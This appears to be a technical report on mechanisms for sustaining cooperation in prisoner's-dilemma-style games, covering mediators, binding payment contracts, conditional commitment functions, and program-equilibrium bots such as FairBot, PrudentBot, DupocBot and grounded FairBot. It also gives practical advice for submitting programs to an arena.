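In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating alone, but several players might still gain by deviating together. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no group of any size can make all its members better off by deviating together. A strong mediated equilibrium has this property when the players delegate to the mediator.

Mutual delegation in the prisoner's dilemma passes this test. Neither player gains by being the only one to stop delegating, and they cannot both get more than 2, because their payoffs never total more than 4. Mutual defection fails the test, since both players would gain by switching to delegation together. If the players can talk and coordinate their choices, this difference is a reason to expect them to delegate.

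The test matters more with three players. Suppose each has 1 unit to keep or contribute, and every contributed unit gives 0.6 to each of the three. Keeping the unit is the dominant action, since a player who contributes gives up 1 and gets back 0.6. Each player gets 1 if all three keep their units and 1.8 if all contribute. Suppose the mediator contributes all three units if everyone delegates, and otherwise keeps the units of those who delegated. A player who leaves alone then gets at most 1. Two players who leave together could both contribute, but they would get only 1.2 each because the mediator would keep the third player's unit. All three together cannot get more than the total of 5.4 they already get by delegating, so full delegation is a strong mediated equilibrium.

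Monderer and Tennenholtz found that mediators can make desirable behaviour stable against group deviations in a rich class of games. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz compared mediators with different amounts of information and identified a natural class that can implement fair and efficient outcomes with this stability. Checking whether a particular rule is stable in this way can be laborious, because the number of possible groups rises from 7 with three players to more than a million with 20. For this reason, Ivanov and colleagues left group deviations to later work when they trained mediators by reinforcement learning.

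### The cost of punishing through delegators

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who delegates alone loses nothing when the mediator defects for them, because defecting is the best reply anyway. In Chicken, where the punishment is to go straight, delegating can leave player 1 worse off. If player 2 goes straight without delegating, the mediator makes player 1 go straight too, and player 1 gets 0 instead of the 1 from swerving.

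*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives a more everyday example, a platform that books restaurants for its customers. If one customer insists on choosing their own restaurant, a platform acting as a punishing mediator sends all the other customers there too. The customer who chose it probably loses the table, but so do most of the people who trusted the platform.

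The Pareto mediator is an alternative that does not punish. Each player submits an action in the base game and states whether they delegate. If at least two delegate, the mediator chooses the actions that give the delegators the highest total payoff without making any of them worse off than under the actions they submitted. Two players who submit "defect" and delegate therefore get 2 each instead of 1. With two players, delegating is never worse than playing the same action directly, because the mediator changes nothing if the other player does not delegate and guarantees at least the original payoff if they do.

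With more players, a player can gain by not delegating if the mediator doesn't punish those who stay out. In the three-player game above, suppose two players submit "keep" and delegate, while the third keeps their unit without delegating. The mediator contributes for both delegators, which raises their payoffs from 1 to 1.2 each and gives the outsider 2.2. The outsider would have received only 1.8 by delegating, so each player would like to be the one who stays out. The punishing rule removes this incentive by leaving the outsider with 1.

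The Pareto mediator also requires the players' payoffs and the actions of those who don't delegate, while the rule for the prisoner's dilemma requires only a list of who has delegated. An adjudicator who doesn't know the payoffs well, or who expects some players not to delegate by mistake, has to weigh the Pareto mediator's requirements against the harm that punishment would do.

### A contract with payments

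A contract does not require anybody to move on the players' behalf. Suppose that a player who defects must pay f to the other. If both defect, the payments cancel out. The payoffs become:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | f, 3 − f |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3 − f, f | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − f by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets f by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If f is above 1, cooperating is better in both cases, so it strictly dominates defecting. With f = 1.5, for example, a lone defector gets 1.5 instead of 3, and the cooperator gets 1.5 instead of 0.

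The contract takes effect only if both players sign it. If either refuses, they play the base game and get 1 each. Signing therefore gets a player 2 instead of 1 if the other signs, and makes no difference if the other refuses. As with delegation, there is still a bad equilibrium, noted by Tewolde and colleagues, in which both players reject the contract and defect. But once both have signed, each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

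The adjudicator has to observe who defected and collect the money through a court, an escrow account or a smart contract (a program that releases payments automatically). If the adjudicator detects only some defections, the payment f has to be larger. If it detects half of them, the expected payment is f/2, so f must be above 2.

Payments can also divide the gains with less loss than programs can. In the earlier example, a program had to let A defect one time in five to match A's outside offer of 2.2, which left B with 1.6. Under a contract, both can cooperate every time while B pays A 0.2, so A gets 2.2 and B gets 1.8. B keeps more under the contract because B loses 1 for each 1 it pays A, but loses 2 for each 1 that A gains by defecting.

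This also allows some deals that are impossible with programs alone. If B's BATNA were 1.7, no probability of defection would satisfy both players, but a payment of 0.2 to 0.3 would, because the two BATNAs add up to 3.9 and mutual cooperation produces a total of 4.

The calculation assumes that money is worth the same to both sides and can be measured in the same units as the game's payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues point out that this is often false, for example when the item to be handed over has sentimental value only to its owner. If the players cannot make such payments, they need one of the other designs.

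### Why both players should sign

Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, studied games in which each player can announce a binding promise of payment without the other's consent. They found that this seemingly simpler arrangement does not always lead to efficient outcomes, even when everybody knows the payoffs and contracts cost nothing.

The main example is a prisoner's dilemma with somewhat different payoffs: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 4 for a lone defector against −1 for the cooperator. Suppose each player promises to pay the other 2 for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each gets 2. A player who defects alone gets 4 but pays 2, and so also ends up with 2. Neither gains by defecting, so the promises seem to solve the problem.

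But player 1 can do better with a different promise. As Jackson and Wilkie show, player 1 can offer player 2 slightly more than 1, say 1.1, for each player who cooperates, including player 1. Player 2's promise to pay player 1 for cooperating still stands. The payoffs are now:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

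Player 1 has made cooperating unattractive for itself, so it will defect. Player 2 foresees this and cooperates to get 0.1 instead of 0. Player 1 gets 2.9, which is more than the 2 from mutual cooperation, while the players' combined payoff falls from 4 to 3. The original pair of promises is therefore not an equilibrium, and Player 2 has the same opportunity to gain by changing its promise.

Whether unilateral promises can achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma depends on the size of the payoffs, so Tewolde and colleagues are too general when they summarise the result as showing that such promises will not. Jackson and Wilkie give another version of the dilemma in which cooperation survives. Their test compares mutual cooperation with what a player could get if only that player could promise payments. With the payoffs used in the rest of this report, a player can pay the other just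 over 1 to cooperate and then defect, for a net payoff of just under 2. This is no better than mutual cooperation, so unilateral promises can support cooperation. In their theorem's equilibrium, each player promises to pay the other 1 if they defect while the other cooperates. This leaves both players indifferent between cooperating and defecting, which is a weak basis for an arena. If a lone defector got 3.5 instead of 3, paying the other to cooperate would yield almost 2.5, and mutual cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium outcome.

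A joint contract prevents player 1 from gaining by changing its own promise while player 2's stays in force, because neither payment is due until both players have signed the same terms. If player 1 changes the terms, player 2 can refuse to sign, and they play the base game without a contract. In Jackson and Wilkie's example, player 1 then gets 0 instead of the 2 it would have got by signing the original contract.

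Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers*. If players can withdraw their promised payments, some may gain by doing so and also changing their action. In one of the paper's two-player games, no set of payments makes the outcome with the highest total payoff a Nash equilibrium. They solve this with a mediator who combines the payments and the actions in a single binding offer that each player must accept or decline as a whole. The outcome with the highest total payoff can then be an equilibrium in any finite game.

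A signed contract is not enough if the players can make more promises afterwards. Jackson and Wilkie warn that a player may use a later one-sided promise to undo part of the contract, and suggest a clause that rules out any other contract between the same parties.

They also found that unilateral promises work much better with three or more players. Suppose player 1 promises to pay a large sum M to each of the others if it defects. With only one other player, that player can cancel the penalty by promising to pay M back. With two others, either of them would have to pay back 2M to cancel it, while receiving only M. Two players can get the same benefit by bringing in a third party to hold a deposit, even if that party has no other role.

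### Commitments for actions that come in amounts

The prisoner's dilemma offers only two actions, but donors, firms and governments usually choose how much to contribute. *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (Heitzig, 2025) presents a mechanism for such cases. It counts only contributions beyond what a player would make anyway. Each player submits a conditional commitment function, which states the most that player will contribute for each combination of the others' contributions. The function must not decrease when the others contribute more.

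With two players, let C be player 1's function and D be player 2's. The adjudicator looks for contributions x and y that satisfy

x ≤ C(y) and y ≤ D(x),

and selects the largest such pair. There is always a single largest pair if the functions have an upper limit. If two pairs are acceptable, a pair made of the higher x and the higher y is acceptable too, because neither function falls when the other player contributes more.

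Suppose both players submit C(y) = min(y, 10), which means "I will match you, up to 10". Every equal pair from 0 to 10 satisfies both conditions, and the adjudicator selects 10 each. Now suppose player 2 submits D(x) = x/2 instead. Player 1 will contribute at most as much as player 2, and player 2 at most half as much as player 1. If player 1 contributed 10, player 2 would offer only 5, so player 1 would drop to 5, player 2 to 2.5, and so on. Both contribute 0 because no other pair satisfies both conditions.

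Suppose each unit contributed lowers the contributor's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, as cooperation does in the prisoner's dilemma. If two players match each other's contributions up to 10 units, each gains 20 − 10 = 10. If player 2 submits D against C instead, player 2 gains nothing. D would be worth submitting only against a very generous player who was willing to contribute 10 units in return for 5. Player 2 would then gain 15 and player 1 would gain nothing.

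Heitzig's mechanism also avoids the earlier difficulty with conditional rules. It does not allow "do the opposite", because that rule makes a player contribute less when the other contributes more. If both players choose "do the same as the other", the mechanism selects the largest contributions that satisfy both rules.

Heitzig's first theorem is similar to Tennenholtz's. An outcome can be a Nash equilibrium of the mechanism if and only if every player does at least as well as with no extra contributions. The proof uses step functions such as "I will contribute 10 if you contribute at least 10, and otherwise nothing". A player who deviates either contributes more than planned or causes the others to contribute nothing. As with programs, many of these equilibria are wasteful. If the two players above could each contribute 15, matching up to 10 would still be a Nash equilibrium, although both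 would gain by raising the limit.

The second theorem is that the outcomes of strong Nash equilibria are exactly those in the core of the game. An outcome is in the core if no group can make all its members better off by contributing among themselves while everyone else contributes nothing extra. With two players, the core consists of the efficient outcomes that leave neither player worse off than if nobody contributed anything extra.

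With more than two players, a subgroup may prefer its own deal. One of Heitzig's examples has three firms that can raise the market price by cutting output, which benefits the firms at their customers' expense. Without a deal, each firm earns about 0.56. Suppose they agree on the total output that maximises their joint profit, with firms 1 and 2 cutting output by 0.35 each and firm 3 by 0.05. Firms 1 and 2 then earn 0.60 each, and firm 3 earns 1.05. No firm gains by leaving alone. But if firms 1 and 2 leave together and make smaller cuts, they earn about 0.63 each, even though firm 3 stops cutting altogether. If all three firms share the cuts equally, each earns 0.75, and no pair gains by leaving.

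In some games, every possible agreement leaves some group of players who could do better on their own. The core is then empty and no strong equilibrium exists. Heitzig proves that this cannot happen for certain types of payoffs, but an adjudicator with three or more players should check whether the core is empty in the game at hand.

The core can also exclude the outcome with the highest total payoff. In Heitzig's climate example, three countries have different costs and benefits from cutting emissions. The plan with the highest total welfare lies outside the core, but he writes that an ordinary Nash equilibrium could sustain it. But with his numbers, country 1 would get 0 from that plan and 5.5 with no extra cuts, so his first theorem rules out even an ordinary equilibrium. The other countries would have to compensate country 1, which would require a contract with payments.

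The players don't necessarily need a negotiator to find a stable agreement. In Heitzig's learning rule, they take turns revising their functions. Each player picks its favourite outcome among those the others' current functions allow, then offers terms under which it would do at least that well whenever it contributes. In his 100 simulations of the three countries, each 30 rounds long, nearly all the runs came close to the core. *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler, 2026) extends the approach to a broader class of dilemmas and shows that a related process leads to efficient contributions when the players meet repeatedly. Both results assume that commitments are binding and that players can revise them over time, so they are less useful for an arena that accepts only one submission.

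### Matching the design to the situation

The main practical difference is whether someone must control the players' actions or observe them. A mediator has to control the delegators' actions, but doesn't need to find out afterwards what they did. Under a contract, the players still choose their own actions, so somebody has to verify them and collect the payments. With programs and commitment functions, the arena can carry out the result itself, or the players can do so under a penalty for deviating, in which case somebody must again observe their actions.

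For two players in a single prisoner's dilemma, a mediator is the simplest choice if both trust it to move for them. A contract is better if they want to keep control of their actions or need to compensate a player who has a strong outside offer. Programs are most useful when the players are already software, or when they trust a computer to run code but trust nobody to exercise judgement.

| | Programs | Mediator | Contract | Commitment functions |
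|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Readable code** | Needed, since each program must read the others | Not needed, but the rule must be public | Not needed, but the terms must be clear | Not needed, but the adjudicator must be able to read each function |
| **Transferable money** | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| **Observable actions** | Needed only if the players carry out the result themselves | Not needed for delegators; needed for outsiders if the rule responds to what they do | Needed, to decide who owes a payment | Needed only if the players make the contributions themselves |
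| **Trust in a third party** | To run the true code | To move for the players as the rule requires | To verify actions and collect payments | To calculate the result, which the players can check if the functions are public |
| **Number of players** | Two or more, but matching code is harder to arrange with many | Two or more, with a check for group deviations from three upwards | Two or more, but everybody whose cooperation the deal needs must sign | Two or more, but a strong equilibrium may not exist from three upwards |
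| **Choose it when** | The players are software, or can agree on code | Both sides trust somebody to act for them | The players can pay each other and want to keep control of their actions | The question is how much each player contributes |

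## Writing a program that cooperates without being exploited

Two CliqueBots defect against each other if their code differs by even one character. An arena can strip out comments and spaces before the comparison, but this doesn't help two players who write the same rule in a different order. No general procedure can decide whether two differently written programs always behave alike.

More robust programs either search for a proof that the opponent's program will cooperate, or run the opponent's program and copy the result. A good submission should score 2 against many different programs that also aim to cooperate, and should rarely or never cooperate with a defector.

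### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent(FairBot) = C:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) traces this program to unpublished work by Slepnev, and its first publication to Bárász and colleagues in 2014. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms can be used to reason about programs because programs and proofs can both be encoded as numbers.

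As long as the axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only if it has found a proof that the opponent cooperates too. FairBot's author therefore never gets 0, and the other player gets at most 2. So if two FairBots cooperate with each other, they form a program equilibrium.

Two FairBots with a limit on proof length cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough. This is not obvious, because to prove that the second FairBot cooperates, the first seems to need a proof that the second will find a proof that the first cooperates, and so on without end. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) describe putting this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the proof search would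 fail and the programs would defect.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

If a proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P.

By Löb's theorem, a proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only when it can prove P itself. This generalizes Kurt Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. When P is the false statement 0 = 1, proving "if P has a proof, then P is true" amounts to proving that 0 = 1 has no proof, and so that the system's axioms are consistent.

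For two FairBots, the argument takes four steps:

1. Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate with each other".
2. Suppose P has a proof. Each program can then prove that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true.
3. Step 2 relies only on the code of the two programs, so the proof system can carry it out. It can therefore prove "if P has a proof, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. By step 2, both programs cooperate.

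The argument doesn't require the two files to match. One player can add comments, rename variables or reverse the order of the rule, and the proof system can still establish step 2.

Löb's theorem avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Critch and colleagues outline the proof for this case. Let Ψ be the sentence "if Ψ has a proof, then both programs cooperate". Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, and combining the check with Ψ gives a proof that both programs cooperate. The programs find this proof and cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate, which is Ψ itself. Ψ therefore has a proof, so both programs cooperate.

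### PrudentBot and unconditional cooperators

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which would cooperate whatever its opponent did. FairBot's author gets 2 from this match and could have got 3. PrudentBot adds a second check to avoid this:

```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent(PrudentBot) = C
       and a proof that opponent(DefectBot) = D:
        return C
    else:
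        return D
```

CooperateBot fails the second check because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes both checks.

The extra check also affects which programs other people submit. A player who faces only FairBots gets 2 by submitting CooperateBot, which is much easier to write. Suppose a share s of players do this and the rest submit FairBot. A newcomer who submits DefectBot then averages 1 + 2s, getting 3 from each CooperateBot and 1 from each FairBot. If s is above 1/2, DefectBot does better than either of the other programs. CooperateBot gets 0 against PrudentBot, so a player who faces PrudentBots has no reason to submit it. Critch and colleagues suggest that PrudentBots could drive CooperateBots out of a population, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive.

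Oesterheld told Filan that exploiting CooperateBot is not always wise. A player could randomly submit either CooperateBot or a tester that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. If the player submits CooperateBot with probability h, an opponent who defects against it gets 3 against CooperateBot and 1 against the tester, or 1 + 2h on average. An opponent who cooperates with both programs gets 2, so an opponent does better by exploiting CooperateBot only if h is above 1/2. To deter defection against the tester, the player could add another program that tests for that, and so on. Oesterheld would expect such a scheme from somebody who knows the research. In an open competition, he thinks a program that always cooperates is more likely to be a mistake, and so worth exploiting.

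PrudentBot's second check requires a proof system stronger than Peano arithmetic. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates. So to prove that FairBot defects, PrudentBot must assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove. Two PrudentBots cooperate when the second check includes this assumption.

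### Limiting the length of proofs

An arena cannot run FairBot or PrudentBot exactly as written above. No procedure can decide for every statement whether a proof exists, and a search for a proof that does not exist would never end. A real program has to stop searching at some point.

DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with a limit of k characters on the length of the proof. CupodBot, or "cooperate unless proof of defection", reverses the two actions:

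```
DupocBot(k)(opponent):
    if a proof of at most k characters shows
       that opponent(DupocBot(k)) = C:
        return C
    else:
        return D

CupodBot(k)(opponent):
    if a proof of at most k characters shows
       that opponent(CupodBot(k)) = D:
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

In 2019, Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Critch and colleagues use it to show that two DupocBots cooperate if each one's limit k is large enough, even if the two limits differ.

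Two CupodBots with large k defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems more generous than DupocBot. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, so it never defects against a cooperator. But the argument that makes two DupocBots cooperate also works with cooperation and defection swapped. In both cases, each program searches for a proof that the other will take a particular action and takes that action itself if it finds one, which makes the prediction self-fulfilling. A submitter should therefore write a program that searches for a proof of cooperation.

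The action a program takes when it finds no proof also matters. With k = 10, CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits into 10 characters, and CupodBot's author gets 0. With k = 1,000,000,000, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects. An opponent can also exploit CupodBot by defecting in code so tangled that no short proof of its defection exists. If DupocBot's limit is too low, it defects against programs it should cooperate with, but its author never gets 0.

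DupocBot therefore rewards players for writing cooperative programs that are easy to analyse. Critch and colleagues also describe a randomised version that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q. When two copies with q = 0.9 play each other, they both cooperate in at least 80% of games.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot would defect against CupodBot and CupodBot would cooperate, but they could not prove it. Swapping C and D in one program gives the other, which suggests that the two should take opposite actions. But this does not swap C and D inside the proof checker, so the symmetry could fail there.

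Duclaux and colleagues settled the question in November 2026 by building a proof system in which the symmetry holds exactly. C and D stand for the numbers 0 and 1, but no axiom specifies which is which, so swapping C and D throughout any valid proof produces another valid proof of the same length.

DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates. Swapping the actions in such a proof gives a proof that DupocBot defects, which is what CupodBot searches for. Both searches have the same limit, so they either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had found a proof that it cooperates, which is impossible because the system proves only true statements. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. DupocBot's author gets 3 and CupodBot's gets 0, whatever the value of k.

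Duclaux and colleagues also wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. The Lean version has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it in about two months. It settles the outcome of 69 of the 78 possible pairings of 12 programs, including each program against itself. The other nine depend on an open question about the length of proofs.

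DIMCID, a program designed to avoid exploitation, defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent defects". Duclaux and colleagues also proved that for large enough k, DIMCID defects against every program, correcting a claim by Critch and colleagues that it would cooperate with CooperateBot. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so DIMCID's condition is true whenever it defects. A proof of the condition would make DIMCID defect, which would make the condition true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists whatever the opponent does.

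CIMCIC, which Critch and colleagues also introduced, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates". When CIMCIC faces an exact copy, both halves of this condition are the same statement, so the proof is very short. An opponent cannot exploit CIMCIC, because whenever CIMCIC cooperates, the condition must be true, so the opponent cooperates too.

### When proofs get too long

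PrudentBot is harder to adapt to a limit on proof length. To check that another PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, it has to prove that the other program's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that proving this can require a longer proof than the search allowed. They construct a PrudentBot with limit k, but whether two of them cooperate depends on how long a proof must be to show that the system has no proof of a contradiction up to a given length, which is an open question. If the proof PrudentBot needs does not fit within k, it defects against both another PrudentBot and DupocBot, and they defect against it.

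The same difficulty can affect a much simpler program, described by Duclaux and colleagues, that cooperates with everybody except CupodBot. It searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot and cooperates if it finds none. It cooperates with DupocBot, but DupocBot may be unable to prove this within its limit, in which case DupocBot defects and the simpler program's author gets 0. Submitters who want other programs to be able to verify their program's cooperation should therefore avoid making it depend on a failed search.

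Finding a proof can also take too long, even when one exists. The simplest version of DupocBot tries every string in alphabetical order. With 100 possible characters, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of length 50, so no computer could finish. Critch and colleagues point out that a program can instead start with the most promising proofs. If it first tries the proof that two DupocBots cooperate, it can finish in a tiny fraction of a second. They left open the problem of building a DupocBot that runs on an ordinary computer and can play against differently written copies. Because the searches are impractical, Duclaux and colleagues proved what the programs would do instead of running them.

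### Running the opponent's program

Simulation avoids proofs altogether, but two programs that each run the other before deciding will never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this by having the program sometimes cooperate without looking at its opponent. This program, called grounded FairBot, uses a small probability e:

```
GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability e:
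        return C
    otherwise:
        return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
```

When two grounded FairBots meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on. Each run has probability e of ending the chain by cooperating. Every earlier program in the chain then copies this cooperation, so the result is always C. The chain ends even if only one of the two programs has e above 0. Oesterheld compares the grounded FairBot to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

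The value of e cannot be too high, because e is also the probability of cooperating with a defector. A program that always defects gets 3 with probability e and 1 otherwise:

3e + 1(1 − e) = 1 + 2e.

A player who cooperates gets 2, so cooperation is a best reply only if 1 + 2e ≤ 2, or e ≤ 1/2.

It is also necessary to check programs that defect only some of the time. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability y when it faces grounded FairBot. Grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)y, and the opponent's payoff is

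1 − y + 2[e + (1 − e)y] = 1 + 2e + (1 − 2e)y.

If e is below 1/2, the opponent's expected payoff rises with y, so it does best by always cooperating. If e is exactly 1/2, the opponent gets 2 on average whatever it does. If e is above 1/2, it does best by always defecting. Oesterheld gives a limit of 2/3 because he uses different payoffs: 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 4 for a lone defector. Because the limit depends on the payoffs, a submitter would need to recalculate it for each game.

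A low e keeps the losses to defectors small, but it makes the program slower. With two grounded FairBots, a chain averages 1/e runs, including the first. The chance that a chain needs more than n runs is (1 − e)ⁿ. The table shows the trade-off for an example arena that allows 20 runs.

| e | Defector's payoff | Submitter's payoff against a defector | Average runs | Chance of needing more than 20 runs |
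|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 100 | 82% |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 10 | 12% |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 4 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | about 1 in a million |

If the arena treats a program that exceeds the limit as a defector, two grounded FairBots with e = 0.1 each defect by accident 12% of the time, which lowers their average payoffs from 2 to 1.88. With e = 0.25, they lose almost nothing against each other, but each loses 0.25 against a defector.

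Most of the runs in a long chain are wasted, since each program only copies the next. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a compiler could recognise this pattern and skip the intermediate runs.

The equilibrium also requires that the opponent cannot tell a simulation from the real match. It receives grounded FairBot's code as input both times, so it can't distinguish them from the code alone. But if it could read a clock or see which program had called it, it could cooperate in simulations and defect in the real match, which would give its author a payoff of 3.

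Simulation works even when nobody can prove anything useful about the opponent. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large neural network, which another program can run even if the network's code is too hard to analyse.

### What simulation cannot enforce

Simulation is harder with three players. If a program runs both opponents with probability 1 − e, each run starts 2(1 − e) new runs on average. This is more than one if e is below 1/2, so the number of runs can grow without limit. Grounded FairBot also bases its decision on only one simulated move, which is not enough for some punishments. If that move is a defection, the program can't distinguish a player who defected first from one who was punishing somebody else.

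Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by controlling the random numbers that the simulated programs receive. Each program reads a list of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is below e, the program makes its opening move. Otherwise, it removes that number and runs all the programs, including itself, on the rest of the list. All the simulated programs read the same list, so they all stop at the same number. A program can also remove more numbers to see what the others would have done in earlier simulated rounds and find out who defected first.

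These programs still repeat many simulations, and when e is small, their average running time is infinite. Storing and reusing each simulation's result makes the average finite.

If the arena gives all the real programs the same random list, the programs can enforce any payoffs that the players could reach with shared randomness, provided each player gets more than their threat point. The simulated rounds then correspond closely to a repeated game. This requires the players to agree on e and on how to use the list. If they choose different values of e, the programs still halt, but the rounds no longer correspond to a repeated game.

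Without a shared list, some outcomes are out of reach. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces:

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If any defect, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each, and everybody else gets nothing.
- If two hire lawyers, all three get 9, whatever the third pirate does.
- One lawyer cannot stop a defector.

Pirates 2 and 3 can deter pirate 1 from defecting if both hire lawyers whenever pirate 1 defects. But suppose pirate 1 submits a program that defects at random three times in four. The other two programs simulate it with different random numbers from its own and from each other's, so each detects a defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other. If each hires a lawyer when it detects a defection, both do so only 9 times in 16. Pirate 1 then gets 10.75 on average, more than the 10 from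 cooperating. If they punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 still gets about 10.66.

Mutual cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium for these programs. CliqueBot-style programs could enforce it, however, because each could immediately detect that pirate 1 had submitted a different file. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared randomness, programs that rely only on simulation cannot enforce every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

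This limit does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here. In that game, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, whatever the other does. When each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff in this way, Cooper and colleagues' programs work without shared randomness. They can enforce any payoffs that independent choices can produce and that exceed each player's threat point. These include the payoffs from the earlier deal, in which A defects one time in five to match an outside offer, and those from full cooperation in the three-player game where each contributed unit gives 0.6 to everybody.

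### Which programs cooperate with each other

The table below shows the submitter's payoff from each program. "Large k" means the limit on proof length is high enough for the relevant results to hold.

| Submitted program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 against an exact copy, otherwise 1 |
| FairBot, no limit on proofs | 2 | 1 | 2 |
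| PrudentBot, no limit on proofs | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| DupocBot, large k | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| CIMCIC, large k | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| CupodBot, large k | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| PrudentBot, large k | 3 | 1 | 1 or 2, depending on the open question |
| Grounded FairBot | 2 | 1 − e | 2 |

Players who write their programs independently may choose different designs. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld proved that FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and grounded FairBot cooperate with each other after one adjustment to PrudentBot. Any pair of them is also a program equilibrium if e is within the limit for the game. CliqueBot is incompatible with all of them.

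A short argument shows that FairBot and grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. Let P be the statement "grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If P has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates. Grounded FairBot then cooperates too, either immediately or by copying FairBot. So P is true if it has a proof. By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof, so both programs cooperate.

Grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, so it fails PrudentBot's second check. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot therefore requires only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least t. This version cooperates with grounded FairBot if t is at most 1 − e. If e is 0.1, for example, t can be at most 0.9. If t is instead 0.95, PrudentBot defects and gets 1.2 on average, while grounded FairBot gets 0.9.

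Oesterheld's proofs mostly leave out the limit on proof length. This matters little for FairBot, since Critch and colleagues showed that the limited version still cooperates with itself and with CIMCIC, but Duclaux and colleagues found that PrudentBot's cooperation with DupocBot may fail under such a limit. Programs that use proofs also need compatible proof systems. Filan pointed out that a program may be unable to prove what another will do if the other relies on stronger axioms.

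CliqueBot is still the simplest choice for two players who can exchange the final file beforehand. If they write their programs separately and the arena lets programs run each other, grounded FairBot is the most practical. It is a few lines long and cooperates with several other designs, though it loses a little to defectors. DupocBot avoids that loss, but it needs a proof search fast enough for the arena and opponents whose code is easy to analyse. PrudentBot is worth the extra difficulty only if a submitter expects many unconditional cooperators.

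### Checklist before submitting

- Check that the program halts against every opponent the arena accepts, and find out what the arena does when a program fails to halt. Grounded FairBot needs e above 0, but it can still get stuck if the opponent's program never finishes for reasons of its own. With three or more players, use Cooper and colleagues' method and store the results of simulations.
- Find out whether the time limit includes the time spent running the opponent. Choose e so that chains rarely exceed the limit, but keep it below the maximum for the game's payoffs. Ask the adjudicator to hide the clock and the identity of the calling program, so that an opponent can't detect a simulation.
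- If the program compares code, exchange the final files and test them in the arena, since an upload may change spaces or line endings. An exact comparison can also serve as a shortcut: cooperate at once if the files match, and otherwise continue as grounded FairBot.
- If the program searches for proofs, agree on the proof system and test the limit on proof length against the programs it is likely to meet. Duclaux and colleagues prove that a high enough limit exists for two DupocBots, but they do not calculate it. Try the expected proof first, and defect if the search fails.

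## Deciding what happens after mutual defection

Programs that aim to cooperate can still end up defecting against each other, so an arena needs a rule for that case. This rule is the fallback. Two rules are easy to confuse because the same pair of outputs triggers both:

- Under enforced defection, the arena carries out the result. Both players defect in the base game and get 1 each, and the matter is closed.
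- Under release, the arena declares that there is no deal and carries out nothing. The players return to their BATNAs, which are whatever they can get without a deal.

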